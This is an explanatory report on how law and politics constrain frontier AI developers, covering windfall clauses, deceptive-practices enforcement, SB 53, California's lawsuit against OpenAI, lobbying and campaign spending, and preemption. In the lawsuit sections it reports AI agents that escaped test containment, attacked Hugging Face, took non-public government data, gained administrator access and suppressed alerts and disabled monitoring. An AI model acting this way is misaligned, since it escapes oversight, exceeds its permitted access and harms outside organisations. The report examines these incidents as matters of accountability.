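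**Directors' authority.** Delaware allows corporations to make charitable donations, and its courts have asked whether a gift is reasonable. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery treated the tax code's limit on deductions for corporate gifts as a helpful guide. The donation in the example is slightly above today's limit of 10 percent of taxable income. At a profit of $10 trillion, the donation would be about 18 percent, which would be harder to defend as an ordinary gift.

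Directors can justify the promise more easily if they sign it early. If they think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single year with $2 trillion in profits, the promise costs the company an expected $209 million, and they can reasonably expect it to help with recruitment and public goodwill. Once such profits look likely, the same promise costs hundreds of billions and stockholders are much more likely to object. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom, because the law already requires them to consider interests besides profit.

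A company might also benefit if a windfall clause makes the race to build AI safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to a mathematical model in which firms compete to build transformative AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. If every firm has promised part of its winnings to good causes, the prize is smaller and firms have less reason to take risks. In the model, firms often benefit from joining and rarely want to withdraw, even after they learn how capable their rivals are. These results depend on how much firms dislike giving money away compared with losing to a rival. Real companies have shown little enthusiasm for the idea, and no frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause.

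Because the rates rise with profit, a company could avoid most of its donation by splitting in two. Two companies that each earned $1 trillion would donate a total of $18 billion, while a single company that earned $2 trillion would donate $209 billion. A company could also sell its best model cheaply to an affiliate that never signed, or spend its profit on data centres before it had to report it. A careful contract would add together the profits of all companies under common control, require any buyer of major assets to take on the promise and limit what counts as an expense. If a company gave assets away to avoid paying, the charity could use the laws that protect creditors to try to recover those assets.

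These protections work best against a company that already has something valuable to move. They would do little if the leading researchers left before the breakthrough and founded a new company that had made no promises. At that stage, an AI company's main assets are largely what its employees know, and most agreements that stop people from joining or starting a competitor are unenforceable in California.

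## When breaking a promise breaks the law

A safety promise on a company's website usually isn't a contract, but public authorities may still be able to act under deceptive-practices law if the promise misled people. That law covers pledges, safety frameworks and blog posts. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Companies that sell shares to the public can also be liable to investors for what they say about safety.

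| Law | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can bring a case | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them | The Federal Trade Commission | An order to stop, with fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful or unfair practice, or one likely to deceive the public | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Court orders and repayment; in public cases, up to $2,500 per violation |
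| SB 53 | A departure from the company's own framework, or a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Securities law | A misleading statement that matters to investors, usually with knowledge or recklessness and a loss | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages, penalties and court orders |

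### From a statement to a violation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used the same test for deception since 1983. It must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

Materiality may be the hardest part to prove for promises about AI safety. Someone who pays for a chatbot to tidy spreadsheets may not care how its developer isolates experimental models, though a hospital choosing a supplier might care a good deal.

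A company can also make a promise sincerely and break it later, which isn't necessarily a lie. In privacy cases, the FTC has dealt with this by treating a policy on a company's website as a continuing claim about what the company does. If a developer says on its website that it tests every model before release and then skips one, the statement is false from that day, whatever the developer originally intended. The same reasoning covers a signatory of the White House accord that falsely advertises an independent audit. But it doesn't stop a company from openly changing its policy before it changes what it does.

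The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often obtains an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A first case may therefore cost a company little money, but it can turn a promise the company was free to rewrite into an order it can't change alone.

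Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The inquiry could let the agency compare companies' public statements with their internal documents, though it is not an accusation.

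California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. A practice is "fraudulent" under it if the state shows that the practice was likely to deceive the public, even if it was not fraud in the ordinary sense. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, so the attorney general can use this statute to seek court orders against it.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large because a court can find many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, under this law and a similar one on advertising. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication as a violation and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each.

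SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrower. It applies to statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages that risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must also tell the truth about whether it complies with its framework. Counsel Stack's copy of the law includes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

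The act requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so they can break it without making a false statement. A developer that skipped a test promised in its framework would violate the act even if it openly admitted this. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company skipped a test, but *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the act also allows whistleblowers to tell the attorney general about violations.

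### Promises to investors

Investors who sue for fraud under the main federal rule must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement. They must also show that they relied on it and lost money because of it. The rule covers private companies too, but a stock market listing makes reliance easier to prove, since courts generally presume that people who buy at the market price rely on public information. A company that sells shares to the public is also liable for material falsehoods in its registration statement, the document it files before the sale, even if it didn't know they were false.

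Misleading investors about safety can lead to large penalties. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after two fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings. An AI developer could face a similar case if it told investors its test environments were secure while its managers knew that models had repeatedly escaped them.

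Vague promises carry less legal risk. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard sued after its chief executive broke the ethics code he had promoted, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017. The court regarded the code as a statement of how the company hoped its people would behave, not how they did. Anthropic might make the same argument about its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of goals.

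If the aim is public safety, investor lawsuits also measure the wrong loss, because damages depend on what investors lost when the truth came out. If a model injured members of the public but the share price hardly moved, investors would recover little.

### The Hugging Face attack and California v. OpenAI

California's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which lasted about two and a half days. The state's Attorney General notes that OpenAI, by its own account, realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

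Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, in the San Francisco Superior Court. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a sincere belief that the test environment was secure would not be a complete defence. OpenAI could still argue that its exact words were accurate, or that the public didn't care about them.

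The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If OpenAI told the public that certain safeguards were in place, evidence that its staff disregarded the policies behind them would help prove that its statements were misleading. A company doesn't deceive the public just by ignoring an internal policy that the public has never heard of.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something a whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or an unobstructed road. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state also fears interference with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack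 of Oversight*).

The nuisance claim is more ambitious than the deception claim because the known intrusions affected particular organisations and much of the danger the state describes is still in the future. California courts have applied nuisance law to modern industries before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld liability for three manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The manufacturers later settled for $305 million. The case against OpenAI is in one way more traditional, because it concerns how a company runs its own operations rather than a product that other people bought and used.

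Besides the Hugging Face attack, the state alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

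OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from OpenAI's instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Problems at other companies wouldn't excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI, but they could matter to the nuisance claim if OpenAI's precautions were as good as anyone else's.

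The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each of the two named defendants would owe at most $200,000. If the judge instead counted one for each of a million customers who received a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

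The case is at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

Other states have used similar laws. According to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*, Pennsylvania and 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop certain cybersecurity tests, warning that the attack may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint also names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum.

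### Why the complaint's title page leaves out SB 53

The title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and Bonta doesn't appear to have explained why. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because a claim about an unlawful practice can rest on a statute that isn't on the title page.

SB 53 would be an awkward basis for this lawsuit. The state's own emergency office had concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. The act's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly, so a false assurance about ordinary containment might fall outside it. And the act provides for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models.

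General law also fits the argument Bonta made to the press. Barmann quotes him comparing AI with cars and toys, which companies shouldn't build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people. The legislature didn't expect SB 53 to ensure safety on its own either. In findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said it aimed for greater transparency, but that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

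A claim that OpenAI broke its own statutory framework would avoid some of these difficulties, because it doesn't require a reportable incident or a false statement. Two months before Bonta sued, a private group made such a claim about different conduct.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the promise at issue, which OpenAI made in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May to comply with the act. The company promised to assess each new model for the four kinds of risk in the EU's Code of Practice, which include harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, with different safeguards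 for each tier.

OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers for them:

- A preview of GPT-5.6 in June.
- GPT-5.6 in July.
- GPT-6 Astra in September.

The same promise is therefore at issue each time, and 12 ratings are missing. OpenAI did evaluate GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and on that basis rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project objects that that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just drawn attention to.

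OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. This doesn't answer whether it assigned the tiers.

OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. That would not rule out a violation, because a large developer must publish the results of catastrophic-risk assessments it carries out under its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law firm adds that developers can publish these results in the system cards that accompany their models. OpenAI therefore has a better argument on cyber risk than on loss of control, because its cards contain a detailed assessment of cyber risk under another name.

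No court or agency appears to have ruled on the allegations, and the Midas Project can't itself enforce the act. If the allegations are correct, a court could count one violation for each of the three models, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or one for each of the 12 ratings, with a maximum of $12 million.

### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

Because SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, a developer that fears enforcement can choose rules that are easy to keep or too vague to break.

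Suppose a developer can earn trust worth $20 million by promising to test every model for a month, or $12 million by promising to test "appropriately", which is so vague that nobody could prove a breach. The developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will break the specific promise, and a 50 percent chance that the state would punish it if it did.

- With a fine of $1 million, the specific promise has an expected penalty of $150,000. It remains the better choice.
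- With a fine of $100 million, the expected penalty is $15 million, which leaves the developer with a benefit of $5 million. The vague promise is better.

A more careful developer with only a 3 percent chance of breaking the promise would expect to lose $1.5 million to the larger fine and would still make the specific promise. Heavy fines therefore discourage specific promises only from companies that doubt they will keep them, and customers can learn something from which companies are still willing to be precise. But the companies that become vague are also the ones whose conduct most needs checking.

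The usual reply to the objection is that a law can set a minimum for what a framework must contain. SB 53's minimum is only a list of topics to cover. To prevent weak promises on those topics, a law would also have to specify some tests or safeguards, and officials may choose them badly or fail to update them.

A higher minimum would also cost money. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the stricter monitoring rules OpenAI proposed would burden smaller developers most and could protect established ones (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California could limit the burden on smaller developers by keeping its $500 million revenue threshold for the more demanding duties.

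OpenAI's two frameworks offer some evidence for the reply. OpenAI probably took the four risks in its statutory framework from the EU's Code. They include manipulation and loss of control, and its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it can rewrite freely, has no category for either. OpenAI promised to assess a wider range of risks in the framework that California can enforce, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. But this is only one company, and covering more risks doesn't necessarily make a promise more demanding.

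Some changes since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 seem to support the objection, but competition explains them better than fear of a $1 million fine. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it made the change in its voluntary policy, not its statutory framework, and blamed competition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI had added its exception for careless rivals in April 2025, before SB 53 became law.

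If a company moves an ambitious promise from the framework required by SB 53 to a voluntary policy, SB 53 no longer requires it to keep that promise. But if the company falsely tells customers that it follows the voluntary policy, the FTC or the attorney general can still treat that as deception.

Enforcement may affect what companies admit more than what they promise. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. A company that had kept quiet would have given the state less to quote, so OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit. A legal duty to report escapes would reduce this disadvantage, because every developer would have to make the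 same admissions.

The nuisance claim could also change how companies word their promises. It concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so a developer that had promised nothing could face the same claim. If California wins only on deception, lawyers at other developers will have good reason to delete sentences like the ones the state quoted. Deleting them wouldn't protect those developers from a nuisance claim if the state wins on that too.

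## Lobbying, election spending and lawsuits against AI rules

Legislatures and courts can change the laws that apply to frontier developers, and the companies spend a good deal of money trying to influence them. A company that dislikes a rule has several options:

- It can supply expertise. Few legislators know how a training run works, so they may believe an engineer who calls a test impossible when it is only inconvenient.
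- It can ask for amendments, for example to lower a fine or narrow a definition.
- It can back a weaker bill, so that legislators can say they have acted.
- It can seek preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
- It can pay for campaigns for or against candidates, or its executives can.
- It can sue, arguing that the rule violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

Preemption has the widest reach, because one federal clause can override dozens of state laws and stop states from passing new ones. Amendments achieve less but are often easier to get, since a bill's sponsor can accept them and still claim victory.

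### Captured regulators and rules that hurt rivals

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal outcome, because a few firms share the benefit of a favourable rule while millions of people share the cost. If a weak AI rule saves one developer $50 million and costs a million people $50 each, the developer will hire lobbyists to support it, but hardly anyone will write a letter opposing it over $50.

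Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for more proof of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They say a critic should show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. By that standard, an official who drops a test because a company's engineers correctly objected to it has not been captured.

A company may also want strict rules. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure hurts competitors more. Suppose a monitoring rule costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.25 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but more than 8 percent for one that earns $600 million. If the smaller company leaves the market and a third of its sales move to the larger one, the larger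 one gains $200 million in revenue. At a profit of 40 cents per dollar, it makes an extra $80 million, which is $30 million more than the rule costs it.

In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a federal law that restricted tobacco advertising. Its competitors, which needed advertising to win customers from Marlboro, nicknamed the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The law may still have been good for public health. A rule that helps an incumbent can be sensible, and officials can adopt it without having been captured by industry.

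Critics can explain any position a developer takes on a bill as self-interest. They can say it opposes the bill because it wants weak regulation, or supports it because it wants to burden its rivals. To judge whether the developer is instead giving its honest view of the bill, we need to know what it asked for and whom the rule would burden most.

### Federal lobbying in 2026

Companies that lobby the American federal government must report their spending every quarter. The reports cover contacts with federal officials and the work that supports those contacts, but not state lobbying or campaign donations.

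| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $7.1 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million | $5.99 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million | $5.9 million |
| Nine months | $5.7 million | $3.7 million | $19.0 million |

The first row comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For the third row, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's.

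Anthropic's spending grew fastest, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of its dispute with the Defense Department. Its report for early 2026 listed military procurement and supply chain risk among the topics. Meta spent far more than either of the others, but it also lobbied on privacy, encryption and children's safety online, so only part of its total went to lobbying on rules for frontier models.

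The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, since the same article says some companies favour more oversight. The lobbying reports don't show which side a company took. OpenAI's topics included safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), but a company can list oversight as a topic whether it wants more or less of it.

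### Who paid for the election campaigns

Much larger sums went through two political networks. Each includes super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates but must disclose their donors. Each also includes a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table separates company money from personal donations.

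| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Type of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | Company |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Public First, a super PAC | $1 million | Personal |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | Personal |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Personal |

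NOTUS (2026) names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity among the main donors to Leading the Future, but not OpenAI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, but the company's employees evidently thought his donations reflected on it. After they protested, he withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Meta, by contrast, used company money to set up super PACs for state elections in 2025.

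Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million donation to Public First Action on 12 February, and a second $20 million followed on 21 July. The total is about seven times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in nine months. Public First Action may not use either donation to influence elections. News organisations, including Transformer, at first assumed that the February donation would pay for campaign advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restriction only when a journalist asked. It argues that the confusion probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors thought a rich company was funding its campaigns.

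Anthropic's gifts can still affect elections despite the restriction. Tax rules usually require such nonprofits to spend less than half of their money on politics. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can therefore spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections. In the second quarter of 2026, it gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supports Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

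Anthropic's employees can also give to candidates through AnthroPAC, which the company formed in April. The PAC relies on voluntary contributions of at most $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### What the campaign money achieved

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's (2026) calculation from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Of that, $21.3 million went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

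Leading the Future had defeated the legislator who wrote a law it disliked, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group hardly gained an ally. The defeat might still have discouraged other legislators from writing such laws. If so, the effect was probably short-lived, because the contest helped the group's opponents raise money. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had received $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

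Both networks largely avoided close races in November. The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrews had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

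Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, and ten won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it had mostly chosen safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Downs and colleagues describe the same problem with judging school orchestras by how many mistakes they make, since an orchestra that makes fewer may have switched to easier music.

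Donors may not benefit even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First's winning candidates matched its positions more closely, and include Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act.

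The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Neither election-spending network was responsible for much of such a large swing. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, several times as much as both networks together. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

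But Leading the Future doesn't need a friendly majority to stop a bill. Suppose a bill has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and has a 70 percent chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is about 24 percent. An opponent who can certainly block it at one stage reduces that chance to zero, whereas a supporter who can guarantee its passage at one stage raises the chance only to about 34 percent. Access to a few dozen members in safe seats may therefore be worth more than this year's results suggest.

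### What would show that lobbying caused an outcome

Lobbying's effect on legislation is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a session without the lobbyists, and comparing lobbyists who won with those who lost can mislead. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and drafts. If so, a legislator who meets a company often and votes its way may have planned to vote that way anyway.

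For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington. On most of them, policy didn't change within four years, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. One of their explanations is that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by the powerful. In a 2016 study of energy bills, Karam Kang found that lobbying had very little effect on a bill's chance of passing but earned an average return of over 130 percent, because so much money depended on the outcome. By the earlier reasoning about escape routes, a company should lobby if the burden it could avoid is large enough, even if it will probably fail.

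Documents are better evidence of a company's influence on a law than spending totals. The case for influence is fairly strong if the company asked for a specific change before legislators made it, the new text matches the request, and the people who decided had previously wanted something else. It is stronger if they say why they changed their minds. A critic also has to rule out other causes, such as a missed deadline or a governor who already disliked the law.

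### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was much stricter than SB 53, the bill that eventually passed. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

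In July 2024 Anthropic published a letter asking for amendments to the bill. It opposed letting the state sue over poor precautions before a disaster had happened, and it opposed creating a new state agency. In August, legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The amendments and Wiener's explanation both match Anthropic's requests, so this is about as clear a case of corporate influence as one could find. Whether it was capture is less clear, because Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and this support may have helped the bill through the legislature.

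OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and some opponents warned that it would drive companies out of California. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The companies got the outcome they wanted, but it isn't clear that they caused it, because some academics had raised much the same objections as critics in industry.

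Newsom then commissioned the expert report that led to SB 53. In July 2025 the new bill still required outside audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Before passing it in September, legislators removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. That is plausible, but legislators also needed a bill Newsom would sign, since he had vetoed the last one.

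Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI lobbied against it. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It also warned that a patchwork of state rules would hurt small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez).

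A year later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training, as it had proposed after the Hugging Face attack, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

This request fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. OpenAI had already begun to pay for stricter monitoring, so the law would add little to its costs and more to a competitor's. But the attack also gave OpenAI an honest reason to change its mind. If SB 53 kept its revenue threshold, the main rivals affected would be Anthropic, Google and Meta, which can all afford the monitoring. OpenAI's motives would be more suspect if it asked California to lower the threshold.

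### Preemption, from a moratorium to a floor

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt in Congress later that year also failed. The Senate vote suggests that few senators wanted to defend the moratorium openly, but the industry did not necessarily lack influence, since the House had passed the proposal.

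President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. He couldn't repeal state laws by executive order, but in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

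The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations. In its original form, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

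On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that turns this ceiling into a floor. If federal law required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a ceiling would override a state's 24-hour deadline. A floor would let the state keep that deadline but would override California's 15-day limit. Some laws would be harder to compare. If a state set a 24-hour deadline but defined incidents so narrowly that developers hardly ever had to report one, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective than the federal one.

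Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto the bill. According to National Law Review (2026), preemption by Congress is far less likely than it was before the election, and many of the Democrats' own proposals may also fail.

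A federal law is much less attractive to developers if it sets only a minimum standard, because states could still pass stricter rules. A company that already complies with the laws in California, New York and Illinois would gain little from it. The industry may now prefer no federal law, which is also the easiest outcome to achieve.

### The lawsuits against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems didn't discriminate in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and so did the Justice Department. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says it drops many important safety and testing requirements.

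A lawsuit can change a rule without a judgment, because defending a law costs the state money and the state may lose. Executive Order 14365 had specifically criticised Colorado's act, so the state also had reason to worry about losing federal money. From the outside, Colorado's rewrite of the act looks like a victory for the plaintiffs.

Polis, however, already had doubts about the law when he signed it in May 2024, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law from February to June 2026. They were likely to change it in 2026 even if nobody sued. The lawsuits may have made them act faster or cut more, and drafts written before xAI sued would help to show which. Colorado's experience is weak evidence that lawsuits can defeat a law that the governor wants to keep.

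### The delay of Europe's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. These duties were to apply from August 2026 for uses such as sorting job applications, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, had made a similar request in June.

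A Commission spokesman said at the time that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November 2025 and the EU adopted it in 2026. Duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

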